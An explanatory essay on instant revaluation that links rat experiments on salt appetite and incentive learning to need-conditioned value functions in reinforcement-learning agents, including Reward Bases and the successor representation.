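# Instant revaluation as a model for need-conditioned value functions in AI agents

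## Stored value, computed value and value that depends on need

Instant revaluation occurs when a new need directly changes how strongly an animal or artificial agent wants something, before it has tried that thing while in need. In the standard example, rats have only ever known a cue as the sign of a disgusting salt taste, yet they approach it the first time they encounter it while short of salt. They have learned nothing new about the cue and still expect salt, but they now value the salt because they need it.

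An artificial agent trained on rewards in the ordinary way would avoid that cue, because its estimate of the cue's value comes from rewards it received earlier, when its needs were different. An agent that behaved like the rats would have a need-conditioned value function, an estimate of value that changes with the agent's current needs even when what it has learned stays the same. A few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, help explain what such an agent has to store and what it has to compute on the spot.

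### Agents, rewards and values

An agent here is anything that senses its situation and takes actions that change it, such as a cleaning robot that has to choose between cleaning one more room and returning to its charger. At each step the agent receives a reward, a single number that marks what has just happened as good or bad. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Rewards alone are a poor guide to choice because an important step often brings no reward itself. The corridor to the charger, for example, is worth taking only because it leads to the charger. So most methods also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, with later reward counting for less.

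Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, a model of how animals switch between kinds of reward, write the value of a situation x as

V(x) = E[ r(x) + g·r(x′) + g²·r(x″) + … ]

Here r(x) is the reward in situation x, x′ is the situation one step later, and E means the average over possible outcomes. The discount rate g is between 0 and 1. With g at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the value of the present situation.

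In the formula, r is fixed, so a given outcome always brings the same reward. This is harmless in backgammon but wrong for animals, as Millidge and colleagues point out, because food is much more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. It is also wrong for the robot, since a charger has little value when the robot's battery is full.

### Learning a value from experience

An agent usually cannot calculate that average, because it does not know in advance what will follow what. Temporal-difference learning gets round the difficulty by correcting each estimate with the help of the next one. When the agent moves from x to x′ and receives reward r, it makes the change

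V(x) becomes V(x) + a[r + gV(x′) − V(x)]

The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the difference between the old estimate for x and a slightly better informed one, which adds the reward received to the discounted estimate for the place the agent has now reached.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the rule with a drive home from work, where the "value" of each point on the road is the number of minutes still to go. A driver leaving the highway expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later she is stuck behind a truck and thinks she has 10 to go, so the 15 should have been 20. With a learning rate of one half, the rule immediately moves the highway-exit estimate from 15 to 17.5. A method that waits for the final result would update the estimate only when she gets home, 23 minutes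 after leaving the highway, and would move it to 19. Temporal-difference learning updates sooner by relying on a later guess (the 10 minutes), a practice researchers call bootstrapping, but that guess may itself be wrong.

The agent ends up with one number for each situation, or for each action in each situation. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this caching. Using a cached value takes little computation, because the agent only has to look it up. But the value is, in their phrase, "divorced from the outcomes themselves", so it does not change when the worth of an outcome changes.

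Adjusting the stored number according to the agent's present need cannot fix this. Suppose two cues both have a stored value of −1, one because salt follows it and the other because a mild shock does. If the agent then runs short of salt, the value of the salt cue should rise and the value of the shock cue should stay the same. But because the agent stored only a number for each cue, and not which outcome followed it, any rule that computes a revised value from that number and the present need must return the same result for both.

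Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, base their account of the salt result on the same point, that the rats must have held information about what the cue predicted, separate from how good or bad that outcome had been. They also discuss a 2009 model by Zhang and colleagues in which a factor for bodily state rescales the cached value of a cue. The model fits the size of the observed changes, but Dayan and Berridge regard it as a description of the result that does not explain the process behind it. That seems right, because for such a factor to raise the value of the salt cue alone, something in the animal has to record which cue goes with salt.

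### Working out worth at the moment of choice

The alternative is to keep the outcomes. A model-based agent learns what follows what, and when it has to choose, it runs through the possibilities and adds up what they are worth now. Daw and colleagues call this tree search, because the possibilities branch. In the simplest case, where a cue leads straight to one of several outcomes o, the calculation is

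V(x, m) = Σ P(o | x) · w(o, m)

P(o | x) is the outcome prediction, the learned probability that o follows x. The need signal m says how much the agent currently lacks something, such as salt, water or battery charge. The worth of an outcome to an agent with that need is w(o, m), and the evaluator is the part of the system that supplies it. *A normative perspective on motivation* (Niv, Joel and Dayan, 2006) treats motivation in animals as this kind of mapping from outcomes to utilities. The calculation produces a recomputed value. In the two-cue example, the agent raises w for salt, and only the cue that predicts salt increases in value.

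Search takes time and memory, and its errors build up as the tree gets deeper. Caching needs almost no computation at the moment of choice, but it uses experience inefficiently because information about an outcome spreads back through the stored estimates one step at a time. Daw and colleagues argue that brains keep both systems for this reason and act on whichever estimate is less uncertain. In their simulations, tree search gives the less uncertain estimates early in training. After long practice at a simple task, the cached value becomes less uncertain for actions some way from the reward, and it then determines the choice.

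The behavioural evidence to be explained comes from devaluation experiments. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters then devalue the pellets, either by letting the rats eat their fill of them or by pairing them with illness, and test the rats with the lever but no pellets. Moderately trained rats press much less. Rats trained extensively on one lever and one kind of food keep pressing, which suggests that they rely on a cached value. Rats that could choose between two actions, each earning a different food, remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

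Some failures of this kind may have a cause other than caching. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a long-trained animal may still predict an outcome, but only vaguely, as "tasty food" where it once predicted a particular food with a particular flavour. They call this defocusing. An illness that spoils one flavour would then leave the value of the predicted outcome unchanged, and the animal would keep working for food it no longer wants. The suggestion is speculative, and they say that it makes the two kinds of control harder to tell apart. It still matters for agent design, because an outcome prediction supports revaluation only at the level of detail at which the agent stores it.

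Researchers also disagree about what "model-based" means. Dayan and Berridge apply the term to any prediction of an outcome's identity, and conclude that the salt result requires a model. Millidge and colleagues reserve it for agents that learn how one situation leads to another, and claim to get the same result without a model. Their accounts are more similar than this suggests, because in both the animal stores something about salt separately from whether salt is good.

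### Three ways to let need in

The simplest way to make value depend on need is to make the need signal an input. The value function becomes V(x, m), and the robot's situation includes its battery charge as well as the room it is in. Temporal-difference learning allows this. If training covers many levels of charge, the robot learns that the corridor to the charger is worth a lot when the battery is low and little when it is full. After that, a drop in charge changes the estimate immediately, without a separate record of outcomes.

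A value function conditioned on need is unreliable for needs that were absent from training. If the function is a table, the entries for such a need still hold their initial values. If it is a neural network, it generalises from the needs it was trained on, and the resulting value may or may not be sensible. Niv and colleagues similarly argue that an animal's habits can direct its behaviour properly only in the motivational states in which it acquired them.

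A goal-conditioned value function, V(x, goal), takes a description of the goal as an extra input, such as a location, an image or an instruction in words. It estimates how promising x is for that goal, and a new goal gives a new estimate without further learning. A need signal is also an extra input, but it describes what the agent lacks ("sodium is low") rather than what would correct the deficit ("find salt"). In a goal-conditioned system, a person or another component has to translate the need into a goal, which is the evaluator's job. Without that translation, an agent might be excellent at finding salt on request but never look for it when its own sodium runs low.

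Need can also enter as a set of weights. Here the agent keeps a separate value function for each kind of outcome, one forecasting the food to come, another the water, another the salt, and adds them up according to its present needs:

V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

This is the scheme of Millidge and colleagues. The agent learns each Vᵢ by the ordinary temporal-difference rule and caches it. The cached number for salt predicts how much salt lies ahead, and the weights determine the value of that salt at the moment of choice, so the agent doesn't have to search a tree. (Successor features, a related method, store forecasts of the features of future situations and assign values to those.) The agent can revalue only what it has predicted separately. If it lumped salt in with everything else that tasted bad, no setting of the weights can revalue salt alone.

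An agent that caches values can still revalue a cue instantly if it stores the amounts of separate outcomes and receives the right weights for them. Instant revaluation is impossible if the agent caches only the cue's total worth.

### The revaluation test

"Without retraining" here means that the agent's learned parameters, such as the entries of a value table or the connection weights of a network, do not change after the need changes. The definition is strict because almost any agent can adapt to a new need if it is allowed to learn. The inputs, the need signal and anything the agent computes from them may change. The weights mᵢ in the formula above count as a need signal as long as something outside the learning process sets them. If the agent had to find good weights by trial and error after it ran short of salt, that would be retraining. Even one small update to the learned parameters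 after a single taste would count.

In the revaluation test, the experimenter trains the agent, changes its need, then presents the cue without the outcome and observes what the agent does at the first encounter. The outcome must be withheld because an agent that tasted the salt and found it rewarding could correct its cached value in the ordinary way, and the experimenter could not tell which process produced the behaviour. The devaluation experiments leave out the pellets for the same reason.

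Dayan and Berridge recount a 1952 experiment in which instant revaluation did not occur. Rats that had always run a maze while thirsty kept heading for the water after the experimenters made them hungry, and ignored the place where there was food. They switched only after they had eaten that food while hungry, so they had to learn to adapt to the new need.

Success on the test proves more when the need is newer to the agent, so the test can be divided into three grades. In the lowest, the agent has already met the need in training. Passing shows that its behaviour follows the need signal, which is useful in a robot and rules out a single cached value per situation. It does not show that the agent represents outcomes separately from their value, because a table with a separate column of cached values for each need would also pass. It is hard to design a hunger experiment above this grade because,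 as Dayan and Berridge note, an animal may well have eaten while nearly full at the end of earlier meals.

The middle grade combines needs that the agent has met only separately. For example, place A offers 3 units of food, B offers 3 units of water, and C offers 2 of each. In training, the agent is either hungry, and should go to A, or thirsty, and should go to B, so C is never the right choice. If the agent is then hungry and thirsty at once, with a weight of 1 on each need, A and B are each worth 3 and C is worth 4. The table with one column per need has no column for this case, and switching between the two old policies never leads to C. A network that takes the need as an input might choose C if it generalises well. An agent that adds up weighted forecasts can calculate that C is best, as long as the values of food and water really do add.

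The salt case belongs to the highest grade, in which the agent has never had the need before and even a good model of the world is not enough. Dayan and Berridge observe that a search tree built from the rats' experience would have had no "leaves" for pleasant saltiness, since every memory of strong salt was unpleasant. A model-based agent that estimates an outcome's worth from its memory of how the outcome felt would predict the salt correctly and then avoid it. To pass, an agent needs an evaluator that can assign a worth to salt the first time the agent is short of sodium. Evolution could have built one into the rat, and an engineer could build one into a machine. A learned evaluator would have to generalise correctly from other needs, which is difficult.

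### Four tastings

The difference between a cached and a recomputed value shows up clearly in numbers. Suppose an agent has stored a value of −1 for a cue that is always followed by salt. It then runs short of salt, and each taste now brings a reward of +2. The learning rate is 0.1. Nothing follows the salt, so V(x′) is 0 and the temporal-difference rule reduces to

V becomes V + 0.1(2 − V)

Each tasting closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value and 2. The gap starts at 3, so after n tastings it is 3(0.9)ⁿ, and the stored value is 2 − 3(0.9)ⁿ. The other agent in the table stores a probability of 1 that salt is coming and multiplies it by salt's current value.

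| Tastings since the need changed | Cached value | Recomputed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | +2.00 |
| 1 | −0.70 | +2.00 |
| 2 | −0.43 | +2.00 |
| 3 | −0.19 | +2.00 |
| 4 | +0.03 | +2.00 |

The cached value turns positive at the fourth tasting and comes within 0.1 of the correct value after 33. A higher learning rate reduces the number of tastings needed, and with any rate above one third, a single tasting changes the sign. But the learning rate has no effect on the top row, which is the only row the revaluation test uses.

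Stored values take even longer to correct for situations further from the salt. Suppose the cue is preceded by a corridor that has no reward of its own and a stored value that also starts at −1. With no discounting, the corridor's estimate moves toward the cue's estimate, which is itself still rising, so the corridor's estimate does not turn positive until the twelfth pass. An agent that recomputes value estimates both correctly from the start, if it has learned that the corridor leads to the cue.

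These figures also assume that the salt arrives whether or not the agent wants it. If the agent could choose and approached only what it valued above zero, the cached value would stay at −1, because the agent would avoid the cue, get no salt, and never learn that salt is now good. To taste the salt for the first time, it would need a policy that sometimes tries actions it rates badly.

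## Two rat experiments: salt wanted at once, sugar water not

An agent that can avoid everything it dislikes may never discover that its needs have changed. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, avoided this problem by squirting salt solution into rats' mouths during training, so that every rat learned what the salt cue meant. When the rats were later short of sodium, they revalued the cue the first time they encountered it. In a similar-looking experiment with sugar water and thirst, rats did not adjust until they had tried the drink while thirsty. Comparing the two experiments gives a fairly good idea of what instant revaluation depends on.

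### The salt lever

The cue for salt was a metal lever that slid out of the chamber wall while a sound, such as a tone, played. A squirt of 9% sodium chloride solution followed, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of 17% sugar solution, and nothing followed a third lever. The rats could not cause or prevent the squirts. After at least 50 pairings of cue and taste, they turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall, but they approached and nibbled the sugar lever.

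One night Robinson and Berridge injected all 12 rats with furosemide, a diuretic, and deoxycorticosterone, a steroid hormone. Together the drugs mimic the brain signals that a sodium shortage normally causes. The next day the rats saw the levers again but got no squirts.

"Instant" refers to this first encounter with the cue, not to the minutes after the injection. Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, wrongly writes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), an essay on the neuroscience of motivation, that the rats changed "almost instantly upon injection". The drugs had all night to take effect, but the rats had no chance to learn about the lever in their new state, because they had not seen it or tasted strong salt since the injection.

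When the salt lever first appeared that day, the rats went straight to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and every rat stayed within 8 cm of it afterwards. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out, presumably because the slot in the wall had become part of the cue.

Twelve rats is a small sample, but the change was large and nearly uniform. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this big if the new state had no effect, was 0.001 for the rats' overall behaviour towards the lever, 0.008 for grasping, sniffing and nibbling, and 0.038 for immediate approach. The last figure would not be very convincing alone. The experiment also had no control group given dummy injections, so the evidence comes from comparing each rat with itself on earlier days and from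 comparing the levers. Approach to the sugar lever did not rise (p = 0.487), and the rats went on ignoring the third lever (p = 0.265). If the drugs had just made the rats restless, or fonder of levers, they should have responded more to the third lever too. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat another metal object as attractive.

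The rats tasted the salt again only after this test. Signs of pleasure, such as sticking the tongue out sideways, were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. But the rats were no keener on the lever once salt followed it than when it had appeared alone, whereas a cached value would have risen with each tasting.

Five days later, after food and drink had restored the rats' sodium levels to normal, their interest in the lever dropped again (p = 0.011), although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the test day. Robinson and Berridge describe this as a partial return to avoidance. The drop is weaker evidence than the first change, because the rats were back in the state in which they had learned to avoid the lever. A separate cached value for each bodily state could explain the drop but not the original approach, since nothing good had ever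 followed the lever in any state.

### Sugar water and thirst

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine had found a different result with thirst. In the version from their 2002 review, which Byrnes summarises, hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both the lever and the chain. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though only the lever had given them water.

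Other rats first had sessions without a lever or chain, in which sugar water and pellets arrived from time to time. Rats that were hungry during these sessions later behaved like the first group, while rats that were thirsty during them later pressed the sugar-water lever much more than they pulled the chain. The second subgroup had undergone what psychologists call incentive learning, which means finding out what something is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

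The successful rats had only ever used the lever while hungry, so they had not been taught that it was good when thirsty. To prefer it in the test, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives sugar water and that sugar water is good when thirsty. The unsuccessful rats had had the same lever training, so they had presumably also learned that the lever gives sugar water. In the formula for recomputed value, they had the outcome prediction P(o | x) but no up-to-date worth w(o, m).

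The same happens when a need shrinks. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, trained very thirsty rats to work for sweet or starchy drinks and then tested them when they were only mildly thirsty. The rats worked less only if they had previously consumed the drink while mildly thirsty. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports incentive learning in mice after they became hungrier.

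Incentive learning may also explain why rats in the older devaluation experiments press less for pellets after eating their fill. The rats taste the pellets while getting full, which is the experience incentive learning needs, so their reduced pressing isn't clear evidence that they recompute the pellets' value from their new bodily state.

### The flap and the lever

Balleine's own 1992 study of hunger counts against the idea that rats have a built-in response to salt shortage and have to learn about everything else. In the study, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a flap to reach food. He tested rats that had trained hungry and were now full, without letting them try the food while full. They pressed the lever frequently, as if still hungry, but did not go through the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but went through the flap often. So within a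 single session, going through the flap followed the rat's present hunger, while lever pressing followed its hunger during training.

The flap may have smelled of food, so the rats could have been reacting to the food itself. Byrnes reports that a more systematic 1995 follow-up found that incentive learning affected the act nearest the food only slightly and the act further away more.

Another experiment tested the need for salt, but with an action as the response. In this 1983 experiment, which Byrnes describes in simplified form, Dickinson and Nicholas gave rats a chamber with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, a lever opened the salt door and the water door opened by itself from time to time. For others, it was the reverse. When the experimenters made the rats short of sodium and sealed the doors, both groups pressed the lever equally often, whether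 or not it had ever produced salt. The shortage did make them press more, and the more salt water they had met in training, the more they pressed. It seems the shortage made the whole chamber exciting, and the rats pressed the lever because it gave them something to do.

Burton and Balleine (2022) report in their review, *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, that when animals learn a cue for a nutritious drink while hungry, the cue can also motivate them when they are later thirsty. This is close to the sugar-water experiment, with a cue in place of the lever, but the result is the opposite.

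| What the animal responds to | Change of need | Does behaviour fit the new need without a fresh tasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Cue just before a squirt of salt | Normal sodium to shortage | Yes |
| Cue for a nutritious drink | Hunger to thirst | Yes, it can raise effort |
| Flap in front of the food | Hunger to fullness, or the reverse | Yes |
| Lever or chain that earns food or drink | Hunger to thirst, or hunger to fullness | No |
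| Lever that opens the door to salt water | Normal sodium to shortage | Pressing rises, but equally for a lever that opened the water door |

The results differ by whether the animal is reacting to a sign of the outcome or choosing an action that leads to it a few steps later, not by the kind of need. This difference is hard to separate from timing, because signs usually come just before the outcome and actions usually come earlier. In the salt experiment the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as it withdrew, while Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press, walk to the food or drink, and open a flap. Byrnes explains the results mainly by timing, arguing that the predictions a built-in evaluator can use fade within seconds. The 1995 follow-up supports his view, but it does not rule out a separate role for choosing an action.

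Robinson and Berridge note that rats in a new salt shortage have not worked for salt when they had to rely on memories of what their actions had earned, and they credit their own result to the presence of a distinctive cue. Their result therefore shows only that a rat can revalue a sign of salt that is right in front of it, which is less than a robot designer might assume. It does not show whether a rat newly short of salt would work out a route to a remembered supply, and the lever results suggest that it might not.

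### Where the value comes from

Dayan and Berridge treat the salt result as a problem in computation. The rats' response was Pavlovian, meaning that the cue triggered it whether or not it was useful. It was not useful here, because the lever was not salty and nibbling it had never produced salt. Researchers had usually assumed that such responses depend on cached values. The salt result counts against that assumption, since only the lever that predicted salt gained value.

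But predicting salt was not enough, because the rats had no pleasant memory of strong salt. Dayan and Berridge discuss several mechanisms that might have supplied the new value.

The simplest explanation is Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution. After enough pairings, the cue activates some of the same sensory machinery as the outcome. If salt shortage changes how the brain responds to the taste of salt, it would also change the response to the cue, without any planning. Pigeons fit this idea, since they peck a key differently when it signals food than when it signals water. The salt rats do too, since more than 80% of them made pleasure movements with their mouths at the lever before they had tasted salt in the new state. But the substitution is never complete. When the sudden appearance of another rat signals food, a hungry rat greets and grooms the other rat instead of trying to eat it.

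Another candidate is the factor for bodily state from the 2009 model by Zhang and colleagues, which they call kappa. In the version that Dayan and Berridge set out, kappa multiplies the reward that the cue predicts:

V = κ·r + gV(x′)

This cannot turn dislike into liking. If r is −1 and nothing follows the salt, a kappa of 3 gives −3, so the rats would run away faster. Robinson and Berridge use a version that adds the logarithm of kappa instead:

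V = r + log κ + gV(x′)

In the state the rats trained in, kappa is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the value stays at −1. To reach +2, the logarithm has to be 3, which makes kappa about 20 with natural logarithms. The sum therefore gives +2 only if kappa is chosen to fit. Dayan and Berridge add that kappa has to depend on the old bodily state as well as the new one.

The remaining candidate is the recomputed value V(x, m), extended over as many future steps as the animal can predict. It works only if w(salt, short of sodium) is correct before the first tasting. Dayan and Berridge state the condition without saying how the brain meets it, and they admit that nobody had yet proposed a complete algorithm. (Millidge and colleagues later simulated the result with separate stored forecasts for each kind of reward.)

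In 1982 Wirsig and Grill found that rats still revalued what they had learned about salt after surgeons had removed their neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with flexible planning. Revaluation can therefore happen without the neocortex, which favours a simple, preprogrammed mechanism such as stimulus substitution over elaborate reasoning such as a search through future possibilities.

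A thirsty rat may need to taste sugar water first because its system for choosing actions has no built-in evaluator and learns what outcomes are worth when the rat consumes them. Daw and colleagues proposed another explanation, in which the rat's model includes the new worth of sugar water, but the estimate is uncertain because the state is new. The cached value reflects neither the change nor the uncertainty, so it seems more reliable and controls lever pressing until the rat tastes the sugar water. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a cue may avoid this problem because the animal does not also have to estimate whether its action will work, but they leave the question open.

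If the first answer is right, an AI agent needs an evaluator that its action system can use. If the second is right, the agent may already have one, and the rule for when to rely on it needs to change.

### Earlier and later evidence

Several other experiments support the salt result, though none is an exact repetition by another laboratory. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, gave rats salt water in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. When both drinks were removed, rats short of sodium preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters swapped the two groups' states, the preferences swapped too. The study shows that rats can use what they have learned about a place to suit a new need, but it doesn't show a reversal of strong disgust, because the rats had drunk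 this salt water voluntarily.

In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (2009), Tindell, Smith and colleagues from Berridge's own group recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region involved in reward. A sound that signalled salt made these neurons fire more only when the rats were short of sodium, and it did so before they had tasted salt in that state. The sound was diffuse and gave the rats nothing to approach, so the firing was probably not a by-product of approach.

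Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger closely tied to reward learning, in rats. They found that sodium depletion changed the dopamine response to the taste of strong salt, even in rats that had never tasted it while depleted. A response to a cue for salt developed only after the rats had extensive experience of salt as something good, and it then changed with their sodium level. If these brief dopamine signals were what drew rats to a cue, Robinson and Berridge's rats should have stayed away from their salt cue instead of approaching it.

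The rats did not keep away, so the behaviour may not depend on that signal, or some difference in procedure may matter. Robinson and Berridge did find raised activity in the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, in a separate set of rats that met the salt lever while short of sodium. But they measured it with Fos, a protein that accumulates in recently active cells, which is a much cruder measure than recording dopamine itself. The result from Cone and colleagues does not refute instant revaluation of behaviour, but it makes it risky to assume that the revaluation works through dopamine.

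More recent work has focused on the taste of salt. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, also found that sodium deficiency changes how dopamine neurons respond to this taste. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models such effects by giving a standard reinforcement-learning agent a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its proper balance. In such a model, the agent does not have to discover what counts as a need, because the designer supplies that rule.

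### Had the rats been short of salt before?

The strongest reading of the salt experiment requires that the rats had never been short of sodium before. Robinson and Berridge call the state "totally novel" for most laboratory rats. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, say more cautiously that laboratory animals almost never experience it, because their food contains plenty of salt. Byrnes is not sure even of this. A rat might run slightly low on sodium now and then, and its ordinary food surely tastes slightly salty, so it could have learned that saltiness is good at such times and generalised. He does not think this is the most likely explanation, but he thinks it is worth checking.

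Shipley and Colwill reported in 1996 that rats in the sugar-water experiment did adjust to thirst at once, without incentive learning. They had used more dilute sugar water, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they tried a more dilute solution. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If so, the rats had done the necessary learning before the experiment began.

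Early experience affects how rats respond even to basic needs. Burton and Balleine describe studies in which young rats ate too little the first time they went without food, and in which rat pups did not look for food when hungry unless they had eaten while hungry before. The same was true of water and thirst. If rats have to learn that food relieves hunger, it is reasonable to ask whether they also have to learn that salt relieves a salt shortage.

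Even so, generalisation does not easily explain the results. Rats know thirst and water well, yet they did not generalise from water to strong sugar water, which they already liked. The salt rats would have had to generalise much further from less evidence, going from faintly salty food during a slight shortage they may hardly have noticed to a solution three times as salty as the sea. They would also have had to do so despite at least 50 recent and disgusting experiences. Cone and colleagues found that the dopamine response to salt changes without prior experience, which also suggests something built in, although their finding concerns the taste and not the cue.

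The doubt affects only part of the result. Whatever the rats had experienced earlier in life, this lever had only ever signalled something disgusting, so a cached value would have kept them away from it. They must still have predicted salt and revalued it. Earlier shortages could undermine the claim that the revaluation needed no learning, and with it the case for a built-in evaluator. An experimenter could test this by raising some rats on a diet that never lets their sodium fall and giving others lightly salted food during occasional mild shortages. If only the second group approached the lever, the evaluator would have been learned.

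## Reward Bases: separate stored predictions weighted by current need

An evaluator for salt, whether innate or learned, can only use what the rat has stored about the cue. The simplest proposal is that the rat stores one value per cue and that its bodily state raises or lowers this value. Zhang and colleagues' factor κ, from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, works this way. It is always positive, rising above 1 with appetite and falling below 1 with fullness.

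Multiplying by κ can't make a cue's negative value positive, but adding the logarithm of κ can. Zhang and colleagues multiply when an outcome stays good or stays bad, and add when it changes from one to the other. An agent could not use this rule to revalue anything, because it would have to know whether salt had become good before it could choose the formula meant to determine that.

They considered letting κ go negative but rejected this because it would reverse the animal's ranking of similar outcomes. They point out that when a whole group of outcomes changes from good to bad, the best often remains the best. Suppose three salt solutions of increasing strength are worth −1, −2 and −3. A κ of −1 makes them worth 1, 2 and 3, so the most disgusting solution becomes the favourite. Adding 4 to the original values instead gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order.

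κ also has to act on the salt cue alone, and not on every cue with the same stored value. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each appetite its own κ, which acts only on cues for that appetite's reward, but they don't model how κ finds those cues. They list this "specificity problem" as work for the future. Rats do solve it, even for arbitrary cues. In earlier experiments that they describe, rats had tasted a bitter or sour flavour mixed with strong salt, and when they later ran short of sodium they drank the flavour on its own.

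The multiplier is also limited for agents that plan a route, because κ changes only the immediate reward in the formula V = κr + gV(x′). A corridor that leads to the salt has no reward of its own, so its value stays the same however short of salt the animal becomes.

### One stored value for each kind of reward

Millidge and colleagues avoid these difficulties by recording the kind of reward during learning. They treat reward as a weighted sum:

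r(x) = Σ mᵢrᵢ(x)

Each rᵢ is the amount of one kind of reward, such as food, water or salt, and they call it a reward basis. The weight mᵢ is the agent's present need for that kind, and it can be negative. The agent keeps a separate value Vᵢ for each kind and corrects it with a separate prediction error:

dᵢ = rᵢ(x) + gVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

Vᵢ(x) becomes Vᵢ(x) + a·dᵢ

The agent uses need only when it has to choose, by computing V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x), so need does not appear in either line.

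A hungry agent is in a corridor for which it has stored values of 2 for food and 0 for water. It finds neither food nor water there and moves on to a place with stored values of 3 for food and 1 for water. With the discount factor g at 0.9, the food error is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 and the water error is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the corridor's food value to 2.07 and its water value to 0.09. The agent has learned about water even though it isn't thirsty and the new water value doesn't affect what it does now.

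If needs never change, all this bookkeeping makes no difference. Since each reward is a weighted sum and the weights are constant, they can be taken outside the average that defines value:

V(x) = E[Σ mᵢrᵢ(x) + gΣ mᵢrᵢ(x′) + …] = Σ mᵢE[rᵢ(x) + g·rᵢ(x′) + …] = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

The two methods also agree at every step of learning, provided they start from the same estimates and use the same learning rate. Multiplying each correction by its weight and adding them up gives

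a·Σ mᵢdᵢ = a[r(x) + gV(x′) − V(x)]

and the right-hand side is the ordinary temporal-difference correction. In the corridor, an agent with a weight of 1 on both needs has a total value of 2 and moves to a place worth 4, so its ordinary error is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, the sum of 0.7 and 0.9. The equality requires one discount rate for all rewards. Millidge and colleagues note that an agent could discount food faster than money, say, and still learn each forecast, but the total would no longer match ordinary learning.

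Millidge and colleagues compare Reward Bases with an older model that also learns a value for each kind of reward, but multiplies the reward by the current need before learning from it. If salt has a weight of −1 during training, the older model stores −1 for the salt cue. Reward Bases stores +1, the amount of salt to expect, and multiplies it by −1 when it evaluates the cue. Both models value the cue at −1 until the animal runs short of salt. Reward Bases can then apply a new weight to the stored amount, while the older model has to relearn its stored value because that value already includes the old weight.

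### The salt experiment in simulation

In their simulation of the salt experiment, Millidge and colleagues gave one agent a single value per cue and another separate values for salt and juice. Each agent met the salt or juice cue at random over 100 trials and learned at a rate of 0.1. The salt weight was −1 and the juice weight was 1. After about 50 salt trials, the second agent's prediction for the salt cue would be very close to 1, and the cue's total value would be very close to −1, the same as for the first agent.

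To simulate the salt shortage, they changed the salt weight to 0.5 without changing anything the agents had learned. The value of the salt cue rose to about 0.5 in the Reward Bases agent and stayed near −1 in the other. They had chosen 0.5 to match how much the real rats approached the lever, so the size of the change was fitted to the data. The model does explain why the value can change sign at the first encounter, and why only the salt cue's value changes.

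It can do so because Millidge and colleagues assume a "hardwired" salt dimension. The simulated animal senses how much salt it receives and learns to predict that amount, even while salt is always unpleasant. They justify the assumption by salt's physiological importance, which is plausible for a rat. The designer of an artificial agent, however, has to decide before training that salt might matter later.

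The agent also needs the right weight in a state it has never been in. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain could set each weight in proportion to the gap between the body's ideal and present levels. A rat short of sodium for the first time would then automatically have a positive salt weight, so the rule could supply the evaluator that the hardest grade of the revaluation test requires. But a rat in perfect balance would have a weight of 0 and should be indifferent to strong salt, whereas real rats in balance find it disgusting. Millidge and colleagues reproduced this disgust by setting the weight to −1 by hand. *Matching salt intake to physiological need in rats using foraging protocols* reports that depleted rats sometimes take far more sodium than they need. A weight that tracked the shortage would predict this only if it fell too slowly as the rats drank.

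### A room with three objects

Predicting salt from a single cue is an easy task, so Millidge and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated room of 6 by 6 squares. The room held three different objects. Only one was valuable at a time, and which one it was changed from time to time. The agent started on a random square and had to reach the valuable object as fast as possible.

Reward Bases and the successor representation performed about equally well, and both did better than ordinary temporal-difference learning, which had to relearn its values after every change in the rewards. The successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each square from its current square, counting later visits for less. Multiplying those expected visits by the reward on each square and adding the results gives the current square's value, so new rewards give new values at once.

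Reward Bases needs less storage than the successor representation. It stores one number per square for each kind of reward, or 36 × 3 = 108, while the successor representation stores one for each pair of squares, or 36 × 36 = 1,296. In a world of 10,000 places with the same three kinds of reward, they would store 30,000 and 100 million numbers, respectively. The successor representation's extra storage lets it evaluate any assignment of rewards to squares, including one not anticipated during training, whereas Reward Bases can evaluate only weighted sums of the kinds of reward it has been predicting.

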